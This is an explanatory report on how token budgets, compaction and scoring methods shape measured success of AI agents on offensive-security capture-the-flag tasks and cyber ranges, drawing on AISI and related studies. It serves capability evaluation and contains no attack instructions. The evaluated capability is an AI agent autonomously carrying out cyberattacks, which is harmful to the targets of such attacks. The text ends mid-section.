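# Token budgets and the performance of autonomous agents in long offensive-security tasks

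## How hacking agents are tested and what a budget limits

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again. Governments, AI developers and security companies test these agents on hacking exercises, mainly to find out how much of a cyberattack an agent could carry out without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran most of the published tests discussed here.

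A stuck agent can keep trying indefinitely, so evaluators often limit each run with a token budget. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The budget is the total number of tokens an agent may read and write before the testing software ends the run. Recent models often score higher with a larger budget, so two testers who set different budgets can correctly report different scores for the same model on the same tasks.

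### One run, step by step

A run begins with a prompt that describes the exercise and lists the tools, typically a command line on an isolated computer. The scaffold, the software around the model, supplies the prompt and tools and records the run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, used a ReAct (reasoning and acting) scaffold, a widely used type.

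The model reads the prompt, reasons in writing about what to try, and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the command and its output to the history, and sends the whole history back to the model, which issues the next command. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle for coding agents, with the full history passing unchanged from each round into the next.

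The cycle stops when the agent submits a correct answer, gives up or reaches a limit. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent learned whether it had completed the task but got no hint about partial progress.

### Why tokens add up faster than text

A model keeps nothing in mind between calls. To choose its hundredth command it has to read the previous ninety-nine again, along with everything they returned, and the budget counts that text each time. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If every turn adds *t* tokens to the history, the model reads about *kt* tokens at turn *k*, and over *n* turns it reads

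*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the number of turns. Take 1,000 new tokens a turn. After 100 turns the history is 100,000 tokens long, and the model has read about 5 million tokens along the way. After 200 turns the history has doubled, but the running total has quadrupled to about 20 million.

Bai and colleagues recorded eight models on 500 software-repair tasks and found that most of the cost came from input rather than the text the models wrote. In a closer analysis of one of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, text the model had already read was the largest category at every stage of the work. Providers store the processing of such text in a cache and charge much less when the model reads it again. AISI's *Setting Limits*, a manual page for the institute's testing software Inspect, includes a sample price list in which a million tokens cost one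 model's users $10 to write, $2 to read fresh and 10 cents to read from the cache.

A token budget is therefore ambiguous until the evaluator says which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Inspect does the same by default, but AISI also lets testers count only output, or a weighted mix such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. A run of fifty million output tokens would be far longer than a run of fifty million total tokens, which may include only a small amount of new writing.

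The rereading is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in during one call. The smallest window among the models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues held 200,000 tokens. In the example above, the history would fill that window after 200 turns, and the run would have to end, having used about 20 million tokens, even if some of the budget remained.

Context compaction removes this obstacle by replacing the earlier part of the history with a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the model summarizes the run so far when the free space in the window falls below a threshold. The scaffold then combines the summary with the last few turns, kept word for word, and the agent continues from this shorter history. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, while AISI sets Inspect's default at 90% of the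 window. Besides summaries, AISI's *Compaction* lists the compaction services that some model providers offer and a method that edits the history instead.

With compaction, total token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls, because no call can read much more than the threshold. At 130,000 tokens a call, a budget of 50 million covers about 385 calls, and more when the history is shorter. The threshold is not itself a budget, because it controls the size of the largest single prompt but not cumulative use. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) distinguishes the two and includes the calls that write the summaries in the cumulative total.

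The summary can also lose details the agent needs. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted their histories partway through and asked models to finish the job from the shortened version. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, finished correctly 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. An agent may be able to find a lost detail again, but doing so takes extra tokens and time (*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, 2026), so some of a large budget can go to recovering what the agent already knew. Evaluators accept this because very long histories also cause problems. The same study reports that reasoning gets worse well before the context window is full.

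### Tokens, turns, time and money

Tokens are not the only thing evaluators cap.

| Limit | What the software counts | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | All text the model reads and writes, usually including rereading | Long tool outputs and wordy reasoning use it up in fewer steps |
| Turns | Calls to the model | A turn may hold one short command or a long program |
| Time | Minutes on the clock | Slow tools and busy servers |
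| Money | Tokens multiplied by their prices | Price changes and cache discounts |

According to AISI, a turn in Inspect is one call to the model, while a message limit also counts tool outputs. A call that writes a compaction summary does not count as a turn. A time limit counts all elapsed time, while a "working limit" excludes time spent waiting for a busy model provider. The run stops at the first limit it reaches, and Inspect still scores it, nearly always as incorrect. A run stopped this way shows only that the agent had not solved the task by then.

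These limits cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. McFadyen and colleagues tried to convert published limits to tokens by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, published caps of 50 to 250 turns corresponded to 473,000 to 16 million tokens, so five times the turns meant about 34 times the tokens. The rate also differs between models. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same coding tasks, so an equal token limit would not have given the two models an equal number of actions.

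In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint experiment of March 2026 by AISI and the security company Irregular, AISI capped its runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular capped its own at 1,000 turns. The two sets of results support each other, but their curves can't be compared directly because the budgets use different units. Dollar costs allow a rough comparison. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while Irregular's ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, observes that comparing an agent with a human expert requires measuring both sides' spending in a common unit, and money is the natural choice.

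Many tests impose several limits together. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark for finding and repairing software flaws, allowed $10 and 90 minutes a run in its main comparison. Raising one limit may then help little because the agent reaches another. *Reveree* (2026) examined this problem in agents that analyse compiled programs. The budget caused 69% of GPT-5's failures, and a cap on planning rounds caused 26%. For GPT-5.4, the budget caused 73% of failures, and the agent gave up in another 24%. Raising the allowance from $3 to $5 a task allowed a Claude Opus model to succeed in 14% of the runs it had failed. In the trials of larger allowances and other remedies, the runs that still failed either used up the new allowance or reached a different limit.

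### Two task formats and the budget curve

Most hacking tests use capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises in which the agent must recover a hidden string, the flag. AISI's suite has 71 of them. Scoring needs no judgment because the agent either produces the right string or does not. *AgentLSD* (2026) cites this and the ease of repeating the same task under controlled conditions as reasons for using the format, but concedes that it models real security work imperfectly. All-or-nothing scoring also discards information about partial progress. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) complains that an agent that completes nearly the whole task but fails to submit the flag gets zero, the same as one that never got started.

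A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must complete many linked steps, and evaluators score the agent by how many it finishes. The Last Ones, an AISI range built as a corporate network, has 32 steps. A run that reaches its token budget after step 16 scores 50%, whereas an unfinished capture-the-flag task would count as a failure. The remaining steps may be far harder and take many more tokens, so the score doesn't show how close the agent was to finishing.

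Either kind of score can go on a budget curve, which plots the share of tasks or steps completed against tokens used. An evaluator does not need a fresh set of runs for each point. McFadyen and colleagues let each run go up to a high limit and note the token count *κ* at which it first reached its final score *s*. At a budget of *x* tokens the run contributes

*S*(*x*) = *s* if *κ* ≤ *x*, and 0 otherwise,

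and the curve is the average of these contributions over all runs. For a range, each completed step raises the curve at the point where the agent reached it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents, likewise imposes lower budgets on finished runs, and argues that claims about budgets are most credible when the comparison uses the same run. The shortcut does assume that the agent would have behaved identically under the smaller limit. An agent that can see its remaining budget might not.

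Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks, once each, with a cap of 32 million tokens a run. The numbers are invented.

| Budget per run | 1M | 2M | 4M | 8M | 16M | 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, tasks solved | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent B, tasks solved | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Budget curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each doubling of the budget takes up the same width. B solves one more task with each doubling, so its curve is a straight line. A's curve matches B's up to 4 million tokens and then plateaus. A tester who had stopped at 4 million tokens would have given both agents the same score, 40%.

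The straight line can hide how many more tokens the later tasks require. B's third task required a budget 1 million tokens larger than before, and its seventh required 16 million more, but the line rises by the same amount for each. On a linear axis, that last doubling would fill half the width, and B would appear to be levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the curve is still climbing at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. B can solve at least seven of the ten tasks, and the test does not show how many more it would solve with another doubling.

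The way an evaluator counts cached tokens has a limited effect on the performance curve in long runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) argues that totals with and without cached tokens grow in proportion over a long enough run, because the context window limits the size of each call. On a logarithmic token axis, a constant proportion shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

### The assumption before November 2025

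Until late 2025, evaluators generally expected agents to perform like A. They capped token budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, and setting the caps low implied that a larger budget would hardly change the result. AISI and Irregular say this was mostly true at the time. According to them, many models plateaued quickly because they struggled to keep track of their work, recover from failures and plan over long stretches. Each weakness does more damage as a run gets longer. An agent that has lost track of what it has tried will try it again, and one that cannot abandon a mistaken idea will use any extra tokens to pursue it.

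Other studies have observed agents repeating work and stopping early. On coding tasks, Bai and colleagues compared four runs of the same model on the same problem and found that accuracy stopped improving beyond the mid-cost runs, while the expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. This is limited evidence about the effect of a larger budget, because a run may be expensive as a result of going wrong early. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) avoided this problem by changing the budget itself, giving a web-search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro a limit of 30 tool calls and then one of 100. The agent averaged 13.77 searches under the lower limit and 14.24 under the higher one, and its accuracy barely changed, because it stopped once it had a plausible answer.

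*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testing bodies ran two models on hacking tasks. One anonymised model regularly ran out of tokens on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, but a substantially larger simulated budget improved its success rate only negligibly. Nearly all of the two models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and most were on an easier set of tasks.

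*CTFExplorer* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in a system that could start additional agents when it got stuck, and still found no consistent gain from a larger budget. When their reasoning failed, the agents tended to use more tokens or start more agents without properly revising their earlier guesses. But in the joint experiment by AISI and Irregular, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, although the two organisations could not say precisely how much of this came from the models and how much from their scaffolds.

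## What the shape of a budget curve can show

An agent that builds on its earlier work will solve more tasks as its budget grows, but an agent that guesses at random will too, because a larger budget allows more guesses. To tell which kind of agent produced a rising curve, a tester has to know what shape to expect from each, and very different agents can produce nearly the same shape.

McFadyen and colleagues use a budget curve whose height is *Y*(*t*). For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, *Y*(*t*) is the share of runs that succeeded within *t* tokens. With *N* runs, the curve rises by 1/*N* at each success and never falls, because a run keeps its score even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This scoring is lenient, and McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of their non-hacking benchmarks.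 Capture-the-flag tasks avoid this problem because recovering the flag completes the task.

### Runs that the budget ends

The height of the last point depends on how the tester treats runs that ran out of tokens. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) studied language models answering mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 output tokens. On one problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong answer after 3,032 in another. In a further attempt, it was still calculating when it reached the limit. Jiang and colleagues count that attempt as neither right nor wrong, because nobody knows how it would have ended. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the idea to agents. If an agent needs *T* interactions to succeed and the tester stops watching after *C*, the tester records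 only the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 30 succeed, 10 end because the agent gives up, and 60 use up the token budget. The curve ends at 30%. With a larger budget and the same set-up, the 30 successful runs would still succeed and the 10 abandoned runs would still fail, but any of the other 60 might succeed. The score at a larger budget therefore lies between 30%, the last point on the curve, and 90%. Dropping the 60 unfinished runs would give a success rate of 30 out of 40, or 75%, which is misleading because runs that finish early are not a fair sample of all runs.

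The bound holds for those 100 runs, but a new set could do worse by chance. When many runs are cut off, a larger budget could improve the results, but the number of cut-offs isn't evidence that it will. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model barely gained from extra tokens on Cybench, even though it had reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed.

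### One task with a constant chance of success

The simplest model of an agent gives it the same small chance, 1/*τ*, of solving the task with each token it uses, however long it has been working. The chance that it is still unsuccessful after *t* tokens is (1 − 1/*τ*)^*t*, which is almost exactly exp(−*t*/*τ*) when *τ* is large. The chance that it has succeeded is therefore

*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*).

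Here *τ* is the average number of tokens the agent needs. The agent has a 10% chance of success after 0.105*τ* tokens and a 90% chance after 2.30*τ*, a 22-fold increase in budget. The curve is S-shaped when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Doubling the budget squares the chance of failure, so it adds at most 25 percentage points to the chance of success, which happens when the chance of failure falls from 50% to 25%.

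A tester who runs one task many times can compare the results with this curve. If success goes from 10% to 90% over a budget range much narrower than 22-fold, the agent's chances must improve as the run goes on, as they would if the task required a roughly fixed amount of work. A much wider range suggests the chances get worse, perhaps because some runs get stuck early on a mistaken idea.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, uses the same equation for failure. Ord was trying to explain METR's finding that agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance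 of success. Under this model, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% task length of 15 minutes and a half-life of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considers close enough given the noise in the data.

Ord's curve plots an agent's success rate against task length in human minutes, and a longer task gives the agent more opportunities to fail. A budget curve plots success against the number of tokens allowed for the same task, so moving along it gives the agent more opportunities to succeed. A tester therefore can't use an agent's half-life in human minutes to predict what another ten million tokens would achieve.

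### Many tasks with different costs

A test suite contains many tasks, and their differences can shape the curve even if chance plays no part. Suppose each task has a fixed cost in tokens, and the agent solves it whenever the budget covers the cost. The curve is then simply the share of tasks that cost less than the budget. If the costs lie evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 million and 1 billion tokens, then between those limits

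*Y*(*t*) = log₁₀(*t* / 1 million) / 3.

This is a straight line on the usual logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase in budget adds 33 points, and each doubling adds 10. AISI also reports a roughly constant gain per doubling in its own hacking tests.

The slope of such a line depends on the tasks chosen as well as on the agent. If the tester adds easy tasks that every agent solves right away, the line starts higher and rises less steeply, even though the agents have not changed.

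The line changes little if each task instead has its own constant chance of success per token, with the average number of tokens needed, *τ*, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 million and 1 billion. Each task then contributes an S-shaped curve centred on a different budget. The average of these curves is nearly straight in the middle, and at 30 million tokens it rises 32 points per tenfold increase in budget, almost the same as before. A straight line therefore cannot show whether the agent needs a predictable number of tokens for each task or succeeds at random moments.

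For a cyber range, where the score is the share of steps completed, a straight line on a logarithmic budget axis means that later steps take more tokens than earlier ones. If every step took the same number of tokens, completed steps would rise in proportion to the budget, and the curve would bend upwards. If each tenfold increase in budget adds eight steps, then reaching each new step takes about a third more tokens in total than reaching the one before.

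A straight line of this kind cannot rise forever, because an agent cannot solve more than 100% of the tasks. In the example, the line stops at 1 billion tokens, where the agent has solved every task. The line will stop below 100% if the suite includes tasks the agent cannot solve at any budget.

### Restarts

A tester can also spend a budget on several separate runs, each starting afresh, and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. Researchers call the chance of this pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of runs. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

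pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

This is the constant-chance curve again, except that the constant chance applies to each run instead of each token. If an agent's success on one task follows that curve during a long run, the agent does no better than it would by restarting at intervals with no memory of its earlier work.

To estimate pass@*k* from *N* runs with *c* successes, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard formula that gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

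1 − (*N* − *c* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*).

If one of five runs succeeds, four of the ten possible pairs of runs include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the earlier formula gives 36%, and this method underestimates pass@2 on average.

Brown and colleagues let language models attempt mathematics and coding problems up to 10,000 times each, and found that the share solved often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If it had had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault on each attempt, 27 attempts would have been enough to fix 99% of them. The faults must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty, and the model had little or no chance of fixing many of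 them.

These gains also depend on a reliable way to recognise a right answer. As attempts per mathematics problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Capture-the-flag tasks have a reliable check, so pass@*k* fairly measures what an agent could achieve on them by trying repeatedly.

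Brown and colleagues had described the straight lines without explaining them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined the results for individual problems. On each of 128 mathematics problems, success followed the pass@*k* formula, so the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased. The average across problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts removes a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall.

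A simple case shows how averaging causes this. Suppose the chances of success on the tasks in a suite are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1), so it takes 99 attempts to bring failures down to 1%. If every task had a 50% chance, seven attempts would be enough. In the mixed suite, the easy tasks are soon solved, and the remaining failures are increasingly on tasks with almost no chance of success. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the speed of the late improvement depends on how many tasks have a chance close to zero.

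*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) fits two models to the data from Brown and colleagues. The first assumes that tasks differ in difficulty and includes a ceiling below 100%. The second gives every task the same difficulty but assumes that successive attempts resemble each other more and more, so the *i*-th attempt counts as only 1/*i*^*κ* of an independent attempt. With *κ* = 1, for example, 25 attempts are worth 3.8 independent ones. Both models match the measured curves well when the number of attempts is large, even though the slow improvement has a quite different cause in each.

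### From 5% to 30%

AISI illustrates why budgets matter for policy with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is enough for 25 separate runs at the smaller one, so a useful comparison is the chance that at least one of those runs would succeed.

The answer depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks, which the 5% average score with 2 million tokens doesn't show. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 independent runs per task would solve an expected 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, of tasks at least once, well above the hypothetical 30%. But if it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, it will still be at 5% after 25 runs.

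A mixture between these extremes can produce the hypothetical result. A model with a one-in-six chance on 30% of the tasks and no chance on the others will score 5% with one run and almost exactly 30% with 25, even if it can't make use of a long run. An agent that needs a fixed number of tokens for each task, and whose score rises in a straight line, can also go from 5% to 30%, but only by working longer on the same attempt. The table compares the two at several budgets.

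| Total tokens per task | 2M | 4M | 10M | 20M | 50M | 200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts every 2M tokens, 30% of tasks solvable | 5.0% | 9.2% | 17.9% | 25.2% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| One continuous run, fixed task costs | 5.0% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 22.9% | 30.0% | 40.8% |

Up to 50 million tokens, the scores in the table differ by at most 2.3 points. In a suite like AISI's, with 71 tasks and five runs of each, that is about eight runs out of 355. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that success rises with the budget but too small to give precise success rates. An average curve that stopped at 50 million tokens would therefore be weak evidence for either explanation.

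By that point, the restarting agent has already solved nearly everything it can. The other agent gains 17.9 points with each tenfold increase in tokens and would reach 100% at around 410 billion tokens if its line continued, but the average scores up to 50 million tokens don't justify extending the line that far.

AISI suggests that extrapolating from shorter, cheaper runs might be a way to estimate the results of long ones. Besides the uncertainty about causes, this raises a statistical problem. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, and that pass@*k* estimates meet neither condition. Points on a budget curve have a similar problem because every success within 5 million tokens also counts at 10 million and 50 million. A smooth line through ten such points is therefore much weaker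 evidence than ten separate experiments.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate how the chance of success varies between tasks and calculate the average curve from that distribution. In their tests on synthetic data, this method reduced the relative error in the estimated power law by about a factor of ten. The method still requires an assumption about tasks that the agent has never solved. With only five runs per task, an agent will fail every time on about 59% of the tasks where its true chance of success is 10%, and those tasks will look the same as impossible ones.

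### What repeated runs add

Ord's theory of agent failure had the same problem of averages. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve has a shape parameter, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Ord found the evidence convincing because the estimate for every model was significantly below 1.

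However, a mixture of tasks can produce this result even if the failure rate on each task is constant. The agent fails quickly on tasks with high failure rates, so the long tasks it completes are mostly those with low rates, and the average rate appears to fall. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no curve of the types METR and Hamilton fitted, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

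Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the agent has a constant failure rate *λ* on a task of length *t*, one run succeeds with probability exp(−*λt*), and two runs both succeed with probability exp(−2*λt*), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This also holds on average across tasks with different failure rates, provided that the mix of rates is the same at every length. If two runs both succeed only as often as one run does on a task less than twice as long, the failure rate rises during a task, on average.

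When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of falling failure rates. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, the results pointed to rising rates. In the later release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test assumes that repeated runs are independent, which may be false if a server fault affects several runs started together. The findings undermine the case for a falling rate, but they do not establish how the rate changes.

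A single long run in a budget experiment shows what the agent had achieved at every budget up to the cap, whereas METR's data never include the same task at two different lengths. Five runs of a task give up to five token counts for reaching the same solution. For the restarting agent, those counts would vary widely, and with 2 million tokens each solvable task would usually have both successes and failures. If each task instead required a fixed number of tokens, all five runs would succeed at the same point. Comparing outcomes task by task can therefore distinguish between explanations that the average curve cannot, although five runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

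### When a curve counts as flat

To decide whether a curve has reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast it is still rising at the end:

*g* = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it into points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau, or less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. They describe this as a convention for summarising the curves.

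In small experiments, a single step can change the rule's result. McFadyen and colleagues have five runs per model on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, or 160 steps per model. If one run completes one extra step in the second half of the budget, the average score rises by 0.625 points, which gives *g* = 2.1. A model can therefore count as having reached a plateau only if none of its five runs completed another step in the second half of the budget.

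With 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five runs of each, one late success among the 355 runs adds 0.28 points and gives a *g* of 0.9, which counts as a plateau. A second late success raises *g* to 1.9, and the curve then counts as still rising. If the true rate of improvement is 3 points per tenfold increase in budget, there would be 3.2 late successes on average. If these occur independently, there is about a 17% chance of seeing one or none and wrongly recording a plateau.

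Even a well-measured plateau is evidence only about budgets near the cap. If half the tasks in a suite require less than 10 million tokens and the other half require more than 1 billion, the curve will stay flat at 50% between those budgets and then start rising again. A test capped at 50 million tokens would show a plateau, and more runs at that budget would not reveal the later rise.

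## Controlled budget increases on single tasks

To measure the effect of extra tokens, an evaluator can raise the token limit while keeping the tasks, model and scaffold the same. Few evaluators of hacking agents did this before 2026. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared seven earlier evaluations and found that only two had varied the number of rounds an agent could take, where a round is one command and its result. One stopped at 10 rounds and the other at 100.

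Wei and colleagues then ran a small experiment in which they tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, on three public sets of capture-the-flag tasks and raised the limit from 10 rounds to 30. Success rates rose significantly, but each further round added less. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, and long runs could fill its context window, especially if the scaffold did not shorten the history. Wei and colleagues recommended that evaluators raise such limits until scores stop improving, and show that they have done so.

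### The experiment by AISI and Irregular

The joint experiment of March 2026 allowed much larger budgets. Irregular's cap of 1,000 turns was over 30 times the highest limit that Wei and colleagues had tried, and AISI allowed 50 million tokens. Each organisation tested models released in November 2025 and earlier models on a subset of its private hacking tasks. AISI's scaffold used compaction, and Irregular's used a similar method.

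Success rose with the budget for both groups of models, but the older ones gained less, and the newer ones were still improving at the highest budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8% of its tasks, so an evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

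The gains among older models are a little surprising, because AISI and Irregular also say that extra budget had rarely changed results until then. Compaction may partly explain the gains, since AISI gave it to old and new models alike. But all the models used the same type of scaffold, which suggests to AISI that the difference between the older and newer groups comes from the models. Measuring how much compaction contributed would have required running each model with and without it.

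The 8% figure also depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of solving a task with every token and needs 100 million tokens on average. A single run then has a 9.5% chance of success within 10 million tokens. AISI made ten runs per task in this experiment, according to McFadyen and colleagues. All ten would have a 37% chance of still being unsuccessful at 10 million tokens, and at least one would then almost certainly succeed before 50 million. The task would be counted as one that only a large budget can solve, although another ten runs might well include an early success. Some of the 8% may be tasks of this kind, and others may really require more than 10 million tokens.

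AISI warns that its curves, including any plateaus, could shift with larger samples. The general pattern is better supported, because Irregular also saw it on different tasks.

### Ten models on 71 tasks

McFadyen and colleagues report fuller results for AISI's capture-the-flag suite. Their data cover ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from o3 (April 2025) to Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each of the 71 tasks five times, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' performance curves were still rising at the cap.

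A model's curve counts as still rising if just two of its 355 runs succeed during the last doubling of the budget, which is a weak test. The result is more convincing because it holds for every model, and AISI reported in July 2026 that the latest models reached even higher scores with budgets above 100 million tokens.

Newer models also scored higher at the cap. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of model pairs in which the newer one scored higher with the number in which it scored lower. The correlation is 1 if the newer model scores higher in every pair and −1 if it scores lower in every pair. For the ten models it was 0.944, so at most one or two of the 45 pairs were out of order.

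The correlation between release date and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was also 0.944. This second figure is less independent of the first than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues start measuring at the onset, the budget at which a model's success rate first exceeds 5%. For a curve that never flattens, the average gain is then

(score at the cap − score at onset) / log₁₀(cap / onset).

If two models first pass 5% at similar budgets, the one with the higher final score must have the steeper slope. For example, if both pass 5% at 100,000 tokens, the cap is 500 times that budget, or 2.7 tenfold increases. A model that ends at 45% then gains 14.8 points per tenfold increase, and one that ends at 75% gains 25.9. Newer models tended to start succeeding at somewhat smaller budgets (the correlation was −0.36), which spreads their gains over a wider range and lowers the slope, but their slopes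 were still steeper than those of older models.

An average over the whole curve doesn't show at which budgets the newer models gained their advantage, and most of it could have come below 1 million tokens. The March curves are better evidence that the newer models make more use of large budgets in particular, because the newer group kept improving after the older group had slowed.

The 71-task results do not independently confirm the March experiment, however. McFadyen and colleagues reused hacking-test results that AISI had collected earlier, and they name the March experiment as one of the sources. The rules were close to those of their main study, but the tests fell outside its controlled design and covered a different set of models. If AISI improved its scaffold between tests, newer models would have had an advantage, and part of the correlation with release date would be due to the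 scaffold.

### The same treatment on other benchmarks

The controlled part of the study covered mathematics, software, medicine and general expert knowledge. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same scaffold. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A separate language model ended the run when three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

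The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the usual published limit to the tested cap. Where published limits covered a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured from the highest limit. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Work | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics, with code | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
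| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, no tools | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs on a command line | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations, no tools | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FrontierMath and TerminalBench scores rose by fairly similar amounts per tenfold increase in budget. The raw gain was much smaller on TerminalBench, where scores hardly rose, mainly because its budget grew by only 37%, against 900% for FrontierMath. The TerminalBench rate is uncertain because it comes from a short stretch of the curve, though all six models were still improving at the cap. The HealthBench score barely moved, even though its budget rose 625-fold.

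The FrontierMath average also needs care because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the gain of 11.7 points corresponds to about one and a half more problems solved. The gain varied widely between models. Opus 4 and GPT-5, the two oldest, levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving at larger budgets, much as the newer models did on hacking tasks.

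That difference between generations does not appear on every benchmark. The correlation between release date and the gain per tenfold budget increase was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, meaning that the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. It was 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The hacking suite has the strongest trend of the six benchmarks, and it is the only one whose data come from outside the controlled experiment.

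### Why AISI reports a 25% gain on software tasks

In its July post, AISI says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues, whose paper draws on the same research, found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on these benchmarks.

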